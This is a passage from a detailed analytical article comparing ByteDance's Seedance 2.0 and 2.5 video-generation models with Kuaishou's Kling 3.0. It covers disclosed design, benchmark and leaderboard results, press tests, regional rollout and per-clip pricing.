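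The comparison also contains slips. The text describes Kling O1 as the most limited model, with 10 tasks, although Kling 3.0 Omni has 9. The table lists Vidu as able to combine a picture and a voice recording, but a later passage limits this ability to Seedance and Kling 3.0 Omni. I would trust the broad pattern more than the totals.

### What ByteDance disclosed about the design

The *Seedance 2.0* report has 28 tables, nearly all filled with test scores. It gives little detail about the design beyond the phrase "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale architecture", and it leaves out the model's size, training data and training method. According to the report, the results of a study in which people tried to tell Seedance clips from real footage influenced the model's visual tuning, but it doesn't include how often people guessed correctly.

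ByteDance Seed also describes Seedance 2.0 as "sparse". A sparse model uses only some of its parameters in each calculation, or compares only some parts of the video with each other, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. ByteDance has not said which kind of sparsity Seedance 2.0 uses.

ByteDance was more open about the previous version. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) mentions a module that passes information between the model's separate picture and sound streams. The engineers selected training videos whose sound matched the picture, and wrote captions that described both. They trained the model on several tasks at once: making video from text or from a starting picture, with and without sound.

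Next, the engineers trained the model on a set of high-quality examples. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which separate "reward" models learned to predict people's judgements of movement, visual appeal and sound quality, and the generator learned to produce clips that scored well. Finally, the team made generation more than ten times faster, partly by cutting the number of steps again.

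Seedance 2.0 probably keeps much of this. Presumably it is still a diffusion transformer working on compressed video, human judgements still shape its output, and the Fast variant takes fewer steps or uses less computation per step. How it generates sound is less clear, because ByteDance's "unified" system could be one network for everything or two streams with closer links.

The earlier papers, *Seedance 1.0* and *Seedance 1.5 pro*, cover text and starting pictures but not reference videos or recordings, which are the most important new feature of Seedance 2.0. It is therefore unknown how the model separates a camera movement from the room where it was filmed. Kuaishou's paper on Kling O1 is more useful here, since it at least explains how the engineers created training examples for references and edits.

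### The weaknesses ByteDance admits

ByteDance had an incentive to present its model well, so the faults it lists are more credible than its praise. The general faults are slightly deformed objects, implausible movement in unusual situations, fine visual noise and distorted sound. Others appear when a scene or request becomes complicated.

The scores suggest lip-sync errors are occasional in scenes with several speakers. In Chinese conversations generated from text, Seedance scored 3.86 out of 5 for matching sound to picture, slightly above its average of 3.75. In conversations that started from a supplied image, it scored 3.42, slightly below its average of 3.54. Supplied faces may be harder for the model to animate than faces it generates, but the differences are too small to be sure.

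When Seedance continues a clip with several characters, it sometimes leaves one out or shows the same one twice. The colours can also change. Seedance scored only about 3 out of 5 for groups moving together when it started from a picture. The launch announcement and the technical report both mention inaccurate text in its videos.

When editing, Seedance and its rivals sometimes fail to follow the instruction or change parts of the picture that the user wanted to keep. Asking the model to leave everything else alone, as the tea shop's owner does, is sensible, but the model may still make unwanted changes.

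Seedance also alters the starting picture when copying movement from a video. It scored 2.71 out of 5 for preserving the first frame, well below Kling 3.0 Omni. ByteDance's explanation is that Kling barely changes the frame but produces weaker movement. An exact first frame may matter more than movement in a product advert, but a fight scene needs the movement.

Extension is one of the functions that set Seedance apart from Kling 3.0 Omni, but by ByteDance's own account it is Seedance's weakest reference function. Seedance scored 1.93 out of 3 for following extension requests, and fewer than a third of the results earned full marks. Google's Veo 3.1 did much better, though it can extend only videos it generated itself, while Seedance accepts any uploaded clip.

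### Seedance 2.5

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026 and doubled the longest single clip to 30 seconds. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) says that users can also extend a clip several times, to several minutes. In one demonstration, the user supplies a scene on a train and asks for another 30 seconds, in which a boy with a football runs out at a station and a man chases him into the street. Extension often failed in version 2.0, so this improvement most needs outside testing.

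One request can now include 50 references: 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips. Kling 4.0 matches the 30 seconds but accepts only 15 references. The higher limit is most useful for scenes with many characters, because each character can have several pictures. According to Cloudflare, an audio clip can also be the only reference. ByteDance says it also improved the use of "clay renders". These are 3D animations without colours or textures, which let an animator plan the movement and leave the surface detail to the model.

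Editing by timestamp lets the user name the seconds to change, so if the fox spills tea between the sixth and eighth seconds, the owner can ask for a correction there instead of describing the moment. *Seedance 2.5*, a set of guides from Runware, which resells access to the model, also covers removing objects, changing the lighting and replacing backgrounds. ByteDance aims these functions at film and advertising, where a client may approve most of a clip and reject one detail.

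Resolution has changed less. AdGreetz, which offers Seedance 2.5 in its app, lists only 480p and 720p, though other developer documentation includes 1080p. AdGreetz also lists speech in 11 languages, including English, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean.

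## How the two models compared in tests

The most detailed comparison of Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 comes from ByteDance, which tested its own model against rivals and published the scores in the *Seedance 2.0* report. Seedance won on almost every measure. Visitors to public voting sites also preferred it, but by a smaller margin than ByteDance's scores suggest, and only slightly when the clips had no sound.

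### ByteDance's own test

ByteDance developed its test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with people from the media industry. Software measured the more objective qualities, such as whether motion stays stable. Experts judged the subjective ones, such as aesthetics, without knowing which model had made each clip. For storytelling and looks, ByteDance brought in evaluators from advertising and game production to check for faults such as uneven pacing or a camera that crosses to the wrong side of a conversation.

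For text-to-video, the report gives average scores from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 0.65 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.43 | 2.78 | 0.65 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 0.31 |
| Audio quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 0.89 |
| Matching sound to picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 0.97 |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 3.56 | 2.54 | 1.02 |

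Kling 3.0 came second on motion and aesthetics. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 2.81 for following the prompt, narrowly beating Kling. Kling's main weakness was sound, and ByteDance's older Seedance 1.5 beat it on all three sound scores.

ByteDance doesn't say how many clips it scored, but its percentages imply 326, because all the picture percentages for these two models match whole numbers of clips out of that total. With that many clips, a gap of 0.65 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The report also splits the picture scores into 30 categories. The category scores are much less reliable because each category contains only about 7 to 14 clips, so one clip can move its average by a tenth of a point.

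Seedance led Kling by a wide margin in some categories. It scored 3.79 for motion in intense sports, against Kling's 2.86, and 4.21 for the rhythm of cuts, against 3.14. Kling did best on emotion and facial expression, where it scored 3.64 for motion, but Seedance scored higher, at 4.00. The two tied at 3.29 on groups moving together.

Some of Kling's lowest scores were for two features that Kuaishou advertised. Kling scored 2.00 out of 5 for following prompts that asked for text overlays or creative lettering, while Seedance scored 3.31 and 3.43. For Chinese dialects and accents, Kling scored 1.86 and Seedance 2.91, both below the 3 that ByteDance counts as usable.

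### How many attempts a good clip takes

ByteDance's satisfaction rate, the share of clips that score at least 4, is more useful than an average for judging how often to expect a good result. On motion in text-to-video, it was 67.18% for Seedance and 28.22% for Kling.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and one attempt has no effect on the next, a user needs 1/p attempts on average:

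- Seedance 2.0: 1 / 0.6718 ≈ 1.5 attempts
- Kling 3.0: 1 / 0.2822 ≈ 3.5 attempts

A user has about a 4% chance of three failures in a row with Seedance (0.3282³) and about a 37% chance with Kling (0.7178³).

The assumption of equal chances underestimates how many attempts both models need, because some prompts are harder than others. If Kling succeeds half the time on easy prompts and 6% of the time on hard ones, and a user has equally many of each, the overall success rate is still 28%. But an easy clip takes 2 attempts on average and a hard one about 17, so the average across all clips is more than 9. A user who rewrites the prompt after a failure may need fewer attempts.

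A clip that is good on every dimension needs more attempts, because good motion is no help if the same clip ignores half the prompt. The satisfaction rates for motion, prompt following and aesthetics were 67%, 51% and 62% for Seedance and 28%, 21% and 44% for Kling. There are two simple ways to combine them:

| Assumption | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three qualities coincide as often as possible, so the lowest rate decides | 2.0 attempts | 4.7 attempts |
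| The three qualities are unrelated, so the rates multiply | 4.7 attempts | 38 attempts |

The truth is probably in between, since a clip with a deformed arm tends to look bad as well as move badly. Kling's odds are worse when sound is included, because only 9.59% of its clips had satisfactory audio quality. Getting a clip with good sound would take more than ten attempts on average, even if the picture were always perfect. ByteDance apparently tested sound on a different set of prompts, so its picture and sound rates can't be combined exactly.

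The models are much closer for a user with lower standards. On motion, 97.55% of Seedance's clips and 82.82% of Kling's scored at least 3, so a user would need an average of about 1.0 and 1.2 attempts, respectively, to get such a clip. A studio with a demanding client would notice the difference between the models, though someone making a joke video for friends hardly would.

### Starting from a picture

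Seedance also led on all six qualities in image-to-video:

| Quality | Seedance 2.0 score | Kling 3.0 score | Seedance 2.0 satisfaction | Kling 3.0 satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion | 3.35 | 2.80 | 43.88% | 12.00% |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.46 | 2.78 | 47.48% | 18.91% |
| Keeping the starting picture | 3.31 | 3.18 | 38.85% | 27.27% |
| Audio quality | 3.61 | 2.89 | 57.08% | 12.61% |
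| Matching sound to picture | 3.54 | 2.83 | 54.94% | 15.22% |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 3.70 | 2.85 | 63.52% | 20.87% |

Both models produced worse motion from a picture than from text alone. By the same calculation as before, satisfactory motion takes 2.3 attempts with Seedance and 8.3 with Kling. The starting picture probably makes the task harder because it fixes details that the model could otherwise vary. Their motion scores differed most in combat with visual effects, where Seedance scored 3.63 and Kling 2.25.

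Kling came closest to Seedance in preserving the starting image, and the two are best treated as level on this measure. About 91% of each model's clips were usable in this respect. Kling had small leads in three categories: natural phenomena (3.56 against 3.44), people of several ethnicities (3.43 against 3.33) and everyday physical reactions (3.13 against 3.07). The natural phenomena scores are consistent with totals of 32 and 31 points over nine clips, so Kling's lead there may be a single point on one clip.

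### References, edits and the first frame

For reference-to-video, ByteDance compared Seedance with Kling 3.0 Omni:

| Quality | Maximum | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 Omni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying out the requested type of task | 3 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| Following the prompt | 3 | 2.52 | 1.95 |
| Matching the reference | 5 | 3.03 | 2.37 |
| Leaving unedited parts alone | 5 | 3.54 | 3.37 |
| Motion | 5 | 3.24 | 2.36 |

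Some of these tests seem to have been small. For instance, Seedance earned full marks on 95% of requests to reuse a subject from a video, which could mean 19 out of 20 clips.

The result most relevant to drama producers comes from the task of reusing a character or object from a picture. Seedance earned full marks for carrying out this task 80% of the time, and Kling did so 50% of the time. Seedance's subjects also resembled the originals more closely, scoring 3.18 out of 5 to Kling's 2.55.

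In editing, Kling followed instructions slightly better than Seedance, scoring 2.24 out of 3 against 2.20, though the older Kling O1 beat both with 2.29. But Seedance's edits matched the reference better (3.79 against 2.71) and did less damage to the rest of the picture (3.75 against 3.09).

Kling won by a large margin only on preserving the first frame while copying movement from a video, scoring 4.31 out of 5 to Seedance's 2.71. It was worse at matching the movement, scoring 1.97 to Seedance's 2.64.

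The two goals can conflict. If the picture shows a woman standing with her arms at her sides and the video shows a dancer who starts in mid-turn with both arms raised, the model can either keep the picture and miss the start of the dance, or begin in the dancer's pose and alter the picture. Keeping the picture also limits the frames that follow, since neighbouring frames have to look alike. A completely frozen clip would get full marks for preserving the first frame, so that score means little without the score for movement.

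In ordinary image-to-video, where no second video conflicts with the picture, the two models preserved the picture almost equally well. This suggests that Seedance can preserve a picture but departs from it more readily than Kling when the movement video conflicts with it. A user could reduce the conflict by choosing an opening picture whose pose matches the start of the movement video.

### How far ByteDance's scores can be trusted

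ByteDance chose the prompts, the judges and the qualities they scored, and it had a product to sell. Blind scoring prevents an expert from favouring Seedance by name, but it can't correct for prompts that happen to suit Seedance. ByteDance did not publish the prompts or the full set of clips. The report also doesn't give the number of experts, how closely they agreed, or whether Kling ran at 720p or 1080p.

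ByteDance also designed the test to prepare Seedance for release, so its engineers could see where the model did badly and improve it there. Kuaishou's engineers had no such chance. Even with honest scoring, a model tends to do well on a test its developers used while building it.

On the other hand, the report includes several defeats for Seedance that ByteDance could have left out. It also places Kling 3.0 above ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 on every picture score in text-to-video, so the test doesn't simply favor ByteDance's style. Seedance's lead is probably real, but outside testers still need to check its size.

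### What outside voters preferred

Arena, a website created by researchers at UC Berkeley, shows visitors two clips from unnamed models side by side and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores like those of chess players. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, the share of votes it should win against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal scores are each expected to win 50% of votes, and a 79-point lead corresponds to about 61%. Seedance 2.0 had that lead over Google's Veo 3.1 in text-to-video on 8 April 2026, scoring 1450 to Veo's 1371. In image-to-video it scored 1449, 29 points ahead of xAI's Grok Imagine, a lead that corresponds to about 54% of votes. Seedance ranked first on both lists even though its clips were 720p and some rivals' were 1080p.

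Arena still marked those scores as preliminary, and Seedance's lead soon shrank when Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 joined the rankings. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives Seedance 1460 points in text-to-video and HappyHorse 1444, so Seedance should win about 52% of their contests. On 12 May, when its leading model had more than 22,000 votes, Arena (2026) still ranked ByteDance first in text-to-video (1457) and Alibaba second (1435).

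Kuaishou's best model was in 19th place on the same list, with 1221 points, but it was almost certainly not Kling 3.0. On 6 March, before Seedance 2.0 joined, Arena (2026) listed a Kling model in 16th place, also with 1221 points. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI rankings, identifies that model as the older Kling 2.5 Turbo. Both lists contain four Kling models, with nearly the same scores on each list, and three of the four gained almost no votes in between. Arena had evidently not added Kling 3.0, so the gap between first and 19th place does not show how the two February models compare.

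Kling 3.0 did appear on Arena's separate video-editing list, which opened in March. Kling-o3-pro, apparently the Pro version of Kling 3.0 Omni, ranked second behind Grok Imagine, according to *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*, a post on a video tool's website.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a similar vote that included both rivals. In February, Kling 3.0 Pro ranked first in text-to-video with 1240 points, according to GlobePRwire's *When Kling 3.0 Isn't Enough* (2026). This press release is a weak source, since it also credited Kling with 4K video a month before Kuaishou added it. But first place is plausible, because Seedance had hardly entered the rankings. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*, which reproduces the 15 February list, describes Seedance 2.0 as not yet fully represented.

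By about May, both models had thousands of votes. These are the scores of Seedance 2.0 and the best Kling 3.0 model in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which also gives the top scores for silent clips:

| Clips | Seedance 2.0 | Best Kling 3.0 model | Gap | Expected share of votes for Seedance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without sound | 1273 | 1250 | 23 | 53% |
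| With sound | 1211 | 1099 | 112 | 66% |

Kling was third on both lists. HappyHorse led the silent list with 1357 points and tied with Seedance on the other. Kling's silent score was slightly higher than its reported February score, so it seems to have lost first place because stronger rivals arrived.

Sound accounted for most of the difference between Seedance and Kling. Voters were almost evenly split when they compared the two models' videos without sound. ByteDance's test shows the same pattern, with the largest gaps in its three sound scores, but the voting results don't depend on ByteDance's judges.

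The outside votes also provide a check on the size of ByteDance's reported lead. The *Seedance 2.0* report gives the share of clips that reached 3, 4 and 5 points on each quality. Counting ties as half a win, these shares suggest that a random Seedance clip would outscore a random Kling clip an estimated 61% of the time on aesthetics, 69% on following the prompt, 73% on motion and 80% on audio quality. The first three figures, which cover the picture, are all well above the 53% from Artificial Analysis.

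The difference between ByteDance's test and the Artificial Analysis vote does not prove bias. Experts in advertising may notice faults that casual voters miss, and each voter gives one verdict on the whole clip. Kling also had an advantage in the vote, because Artificial Analysis compared its 1080p output with Seedance's 720p. Still, for ordinary silent clips, the models probably differ much less than ByteDance's test suggests.

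Producers need to know whether a model keeps a character's face the same across 20 shots and how many failed attempts come before a good clip. The two voting sites don't measure these things, because people vote on single clips.

### Rankings in late 2026

By November 2026, neither ByteDance nor Kuaishou led the main rankings. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 had debuted in the top three of Arena's video list at the start of September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. On 5 November, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video lists, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*.

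For the week of 9–15 November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ranked Seedance 2.0 sixth, its successor Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth. The article's opening summary of the leading Chinese video models doesn't include any version of Kling. The order of the two Seedance models doesn't prove that the older one is better, since Arena treats scores within the margin of error as ties. Two of the main improvements in 2.5 are longer clips and larger sets of references, which may also do little to win votes on a short clip.

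Artificial Analysis' rankings also changed. In November, its top three models for quality included one with open weights, which anyone can download and run, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

The two companies' models were more evenly matched in SuperCLUE, a Chinese test. In its image-to-video ranking of 23 October, Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63 and Kling V3 Pro, evidently the Pro version of Kling 3.0, scored 64.06. SuperCLUE treats differences of less than one point as ties, so the two shared third place among Chinese models, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). MiniMax H3 was first with 71.46 and Wan 3.0 second with 66.63.

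ByteDance's new model tied with Kuaishou's old one in this test. SuperCLUE gave zero points for tasks that a model could not complete, and Seedance 2.5 lost points this way because of its limits on real people, clip length and content. Its finished clips may therefore have been better than its total suggests. Counting a refusal as zero is still reasonable, because a refusal is as useless as a bad clip to a user whose project depends on real faces.

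### Press and academic tests

The earliest direct comparison in the press was Wallstreetcn's *Domestic Video Model Evaluation* (2026), published for investors on 11 February. Its seven sets of prompts covered a Japanese-style animation, a city at night, an animated crying scene, a real person crying, sport, converting one video into another, and lip sync. The testers found Seedance better at storytelling and Kling better for professional image quality. They preferred how Kling rendered lighting, skin, facial expressions and running, and noticed more detail in its background rain.

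This seems to contradict ByteDance's scores, which put Seedance ahead on both aesthetics and motion. Resolution may explain part of the difference, since only Kling could produce 1080p and extra pixels help most with details like skin and rain. Seven sets of prompts are also far too few to show which model is better, especially as the article doesn't give the number of attempts per model.

In one test, Seedance completely failed to turn live-action footage into a Disney-style animation. Kling finished the task, though the result was stiff and its music came straight from the original video. ByteDance was still limiting access that week, so the early service, rather than the model, may have caused the failure. Despite its complaints, Wallstreetcn concluded that the two were the world's strongest video models at the time.

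In June, the Chinese business site TMTPost published *米哈游创始人放弃的AI表演，Seedance2.0、可灵、快乐马谁能成？*, a test of AI acting that compared Seedance 2.0, HappyHorse and Kling. Its introduction doesn't specify the version of Kling. The testers wrote a short film about the death of a witness, in which investigators and suspects face each other across a table. They gave every model the same reference pictures, adapted the prompts to each model's style, and allowed two to four attempts at each shot.

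The first role was the head of the inquiry, a powerful middle-aged woman who announces the death and suspects everyone in the room. Seedance's best take was its fourth, in which she sits down and looks coldly from one side to the other. The testers admired the acting in its second take, where she looks hesitant and almost sorry, but rejected the take as too soft for the part. In Kling's version, she is an impatient manager who sits down quickly, sighs, announces the death and stares at her main suspect.

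As the rejected take shows, a clip can score well on motion, looks and even acting and still be wrong for the scene. A director with a firm idea of a character will therefore probably need more attempts than the number calculated from ByteDance's satisfaction rates.

Later press tests gave more weight to the whole process of making a video. 雷峰网's *实测 Seedance 2.5 vs 可灵 3.0，谁能让我们无痛当上视频导演？*, from September, found that Seedance 2.5 and Kling 3.0 differed in workflow as well as picture quality. In November, DoNews set out to compare Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and two other models by how reliably they produce a usable clip, counting speed and failed attempts as well as picture quality. These criteria are closer to what a working producer pays for than a vote on two finished clips is.

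The academic dataset *TREND-10K* includes clips from both models but has no published separate scores for them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory asked students to rate its 10,000 videos on technical quality, aesthetics and how strongly they look AI-generated. At least 15 people rated each video. The researchers made 1,062 of the videos with 11 models, including Seedance 2.0 and the standard version of Kling 3.0.

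The researchers assigned prompts to the models at random, so comparing average ratings would be reasonably fair even though the models received different prompts. If the clips were spread evenly, each model would have about 97, enough to detect a large difference in quality but not one as small as Artificial Analysis found for silent clips. The ratings of how AI-generated the clips look would be especially useful, because ByteDance has not published the results of its own study of how real Seedance clips look.

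## How each model reached its users

The company that makes a clip may not be the one that issues the user's account or shows the result. In February 2026, a user in Chengdu could log in to Jimeng with a Douyin account, make a clip with Seedance 2.0 and post it on Kuaishou. Douyin supplied only the login in that case, so its billion viewers can't all be counted as Seedance users.

| | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
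| --- | --- | --- |
| Where users make clips | Jimeng, Doubao and Xiaoyunque; later CapCut, Dreamina and outside platforms | Kling's own website and app; outside platforms |
| Account needed at first | An account with one of ByteDance's Chinese apps | A Kling account with the top subscription |
| Where people watch the clips | Any feed that accepts uploads, including Douyin, X and YouTube | Any feed that accepts uploads, including Kuaishou |

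### Seedance 2.0 in China

During the February test, people could use Seedance 2.0 only in mainland China, through Jimeng and Doubao, according to Lu's article for the Chinese news site Jiemian, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access*. An unofficial guide, *Mastering 5 Ways to Use Seedance 2.0* from apiyis.pages.dev, describes logging in to Jimeng with a Douyin account.

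At the official launch, ByteDance also made Seedance 2.0 available through Model Ark, the Volcano Engine platform where companies try and rent models, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.0*. People could also use it in Xiaoyunque, an app for small businesses and social media creators that ByteDance calls Pippit abroad. Free users of Xiaoyunque could make one video a day, and new Jimeng subscribers could try Seedance for seven days for 1 yuan, according to CyberLink's *How to Use Seedance 2.0 in the US*. CyberLink sells video software and promotes an alternative in the guide, but it had little reason to understate the price of Seedance.

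Companies had less access at launch than individuals did. On 4 March, CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that Volcano Engine had published a price for API access to the model but was not yet selling it widely. Only ByteDance's own teams and a first group of invited companies, including a leading producer of animation based on comics, had API access.

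The mainland restriction created a resale market within days. Jimeng charges credits for each video, and users who run out have to buy a membership to get more. Lu reported that sellers offered foreigners credit top-ups or registered accounts, and that some claimed to have made more than $8,000 in two days, though that claim may itself have been advertising. Other people shared instructions for downloading the Chinese apps and getting around the barriers. Some foreigners said they would pay extra for a model available for 1 yuan in China, so there was clearly demand abroad before ByteDance tried to meet it.

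### Queues and the shortage of computing power

Over the Lunar New Year holiday, users waited up to ten hours for a 12- to 15-second video, according to Cheng's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, an article based on interviews by the Chinese business publication 36Kr. Lu had put generation time at under a minute, so almost all of that wait was queuing. ByteDance soon let Jimeng users who subscribed and bought credits move up the queue. Free users were therefore limited by both the number of videos allowed and the wait for each.

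At the end of 2025 Zeng Yan, who leads the Seedance team, wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Some colleagues preferred about 100 billion, partly because computing power for training was already tight. A senior executive offered to find the resources, and the heads of the research division backed Zeng. ByteDance has never published the final size, so this account relies on unnamed insiders. If this account is right, the larger size made Seedance better but probably also lengthened the queues, since a larger model usually needs more computing for every clip. The "sparse" design that ByteDance mentions would reduce the extra computing but not necessarily eliminate it.

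Cheng reported that Seedance also ranked behind ByteDance's language models for access to chips, and that its engineers trained it on less advanced chips than American rivals use. Finding suitable chips is somewhat easier for generating users' clips. An entrepreneur told 36Kr that video models need less memory bandwidth than language models do, so a company can run them on cheaper Chinese chips. The best Nvidia chips have a large advantage in bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory.

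In April, Volcano Engine opened sales to all companies, but customers that wanted the full service had to sign a contract for at least 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) a year. The full service could handle many requests at once and use the faces of real people who had given permission, both of which a studio needs to make dramas in bulk. At about 1 yuan per second of video, the minimum contract would cover more than 300 dramas of 100 minutes each, even with five attempts for every usable shot. Some smaller companies tried to pool their orders to reach the minimum.

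This was probably partly rationing, because a few large contracts make demand easier to predict. But Volcano Engine's salespeople were also pursuing customers. Zhou Zhipeng, a co-founder of the production company Small Design, took six calls from them during one hike in March. Zhou could afford the contract but hesitated because it would tie his company to Seedance for a year, even if a better model appeared. He signed after the hike and expected to spend 20 to 30 million yuan a year. The contract locked in customers while ByteDance was ahead, which would have been useful to ByteDance even if it had plenty of chips.

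Kling users also reported long waits after the launch of 3.0, according to *Kling AI 3.0 Arrives, Puts Cinematic Control in Everyone's Hands* on BriefGlance, a minor news site. Kuaishou plans capital spending of 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025, with much of it going to computing for Kling and its other large models. It spent most of this in the first half of the year and intends to rent more of Kling's computing power from now on, according to 每经网. ByteDance plans to spend about 200 billion yuan, nearly eight times as much, as 刘 noted. But that budget also covers Doubao and many other products, so Seedance doesn't necessarily have eight times Kling's capacity.

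### Seedance 2.0 abroad

ByteDance had meant to release the model worldwide soon after the Chinese launch. On 14 March, The Information reported that the company had put the global release on hold after copyright disputes with Hollywood. The pause was short. Within two weeks ByteDance began offering the model in CapCut, one group of countries at a time. These dates come from CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026):

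| Date in 2026 | Where CapCut offered Seedance 2.0 |
| --- | --- |
| By 25 March | Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico |
| 25 March | More countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East |
| 28 March | More countries in those regions and in Europe |
| 31 March | Japan |
| 7 April | The United States |

American users waited nearly eight weeks after the official launch in China. Even in the listed countries, only some paying users had the model at first, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance quietly rolls out Seedance 2.0 globally* (2026). CapCut also blocked these users from making videos from pictures or footage with real faces.

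The Next Web (2026) noted that the first seven countries did not include the United States or India, the two markets where ByteDance faces the most complicated regulation. The United States followed a week after that article. CapCut did not name India or any individual European country in its updates up to April.

CapCut planned to add Seedance 2.0 to Dreamina and Pippit over the following weeks. People could also use it without a ByteDance account. Adobe offers the model and its Fast variant to anyone who logs in to Firefly with an Adobe ID. Higgsfield, an American start-up that sells access to many companies' models, had an exclusive partnership with ByteDance soon after the February launch, according to 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*. Its customers can send the same request to several models and keep the best clip.

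ByteDance again started in China with Seedance 2.5, although the wait for users abroad seems to have been shorter. At the July launch it offered the model in Jimeng and Doubao Pro and promised foreign developers access later. The model is now also available on the international site, according to Dreamina's *Text to Video Generator*, and in the desktop version of CapCut, according to CapCut's *AI Video Generator with Seedance 2.5*. Access to the 4K version is still limited. In October ByteDance gave it to 20 studios and directors worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026).

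### Kling 3.0: top subscribers first

Kuaishou limited early access to Kling 3.0 by price, whereas ByteDance had limited access to Seedance 2.0 by country and by queue. Ultra subscribers got early access through Kling's website. Kling AI promised public access "soon", and a YouTube channel with early access expected the cheaper subscriptions to follow within a week, according to The Decoder. Kuaishou announced no restriction by country, so Americans with the right subscription could use Kling 3.0 in its first week. Those who wanted Seedance 2.0 were trying to get access through strangers' Jimeng accounts.

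Kuaishou first let people try Kling in June 2024, in its Chinese app KuaiYing, the company's counterpart to the Jianying editor. A separate website and an international version followed that summer. By 2026 Kling's customers no longer needed the Kuaishou app, which mainly serves as a place to watch the finished videos.

By the launch of 3.0, Kling had served more than 60 million creators and more than 30,000 companies, according to Kuaishou figures carried by the Malaysian news agency Bernama. The creators had made over 600 million videos, or about ten each in 20 months. That average suggests most of them tried Kling a few times and left, so far fewer people probably paid for it.

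According to 钛媒体, 70% to 75% of Kling's revenue comes from outside China, especially North America. For Seedance 2.0, the share of requests from abroad rose from a third to a half by the end of June. Revenue and requests can't be compared exactly, but Kling's business relied more on foreign customers.

Kuaishou released Kling 4.0 in the same order, starting with subscribers. It opened the model to companies and developers worldwide on 28 October, 每经网 reported. Its chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, told investors that company use and professional subscriptions were both growing (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*).

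### What a 15-second clip cost

Individuals paid for Seedance with credits and subscriptions in February, so a clip had no single price. The earliest list price is the one that Volcano Engine published in early March: 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan if the request includes a video to edit. A 15-second clip uses 308,880 tokens, CnTechPost reported. A token here is a unit of video, and the number fits a simple formula:

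tokens = width × height × frames / 1,024

Fifteen seconds at 24 frames a second is 360 frames. At 1,248 by 704 pixels, slightly smaller than the usual 720p, the formula gives exactly 308,880. The clip therefore cost 0.30888 × 46 ≈ 14.2 yuan, or about $2.06, which TechNode (2026) rounded to $0.14 a second.

The other sellers quote a rate per second, a rate per token or the price of a shorter clip. Converted to 15 seconds at 720p, their prices are:

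| Model | Seller | Period | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 | Volcano Engine, China | March 2026 | $2.06 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Higgsfield, US | Spring 2026 | $4.50 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | Higgsfield, US | Spring 2026 | $3.60 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Segmind | Undated | $2.39 |
| Seedance 2.5 | APIYI | August 2026 | About $4.05 |

*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives Higgsfield's prices as $0.30 a second for the standard model and $0.24 for Fast. Higgsfield's customers paid more than twice the Chinese price. Being abroad does not fully explain the difference, because Segmind, another outside provider, added only about 16%, according to its *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*. Segmind also sells higher resolutions, and by the same formula a 15-second clip costs about $5.90 in 1080p and $12.30 in 4K.

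The newest model, Seedance 2.5, costs more than Seedance 2.0, which is unusual for AI services. The reseller APIYI (2026) puts its price per token at about 1.5 times that of 2.0, and in August APIYI raised its own charge for five seconds from $0.90 to $1.35. If Volcano Engine's Chinese prices differ by the same ratio, a 15-second clip from Seedance 2.5 costs about 21 yuan there. 钛媒体 puts the price of a rival model, MiniMax H3, at 0.8 yuan a second and says this is one-twelfth of Seedance 2.5's price, which implies almost 10 yuan a second for Seedance 2.5. APIYI charges under 2 yuan a second, so 钛媒体's ratio is probably wrong.

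Kling's prices are harder to convert because the value of a credit depends on the subscription. A 15-second clip in 1080p with sound cost 180 credits in February. One user called the service "highway robbery for the creative mind", according to BriefGlance. Companies in China paid less for Kling than for Seedance. Cheng reported that Seedance 2.0 cost nearly twice as much as Chinese models of the same generation, and that Kuaishou offered discounts of 20% to 30% on Kling to win customers back. If that ratio applies to Kling, 15 seconds cost roughly 8 yuan at list price and about 6 with the discount. ByteDance gave no discounts, even to its own businesses.

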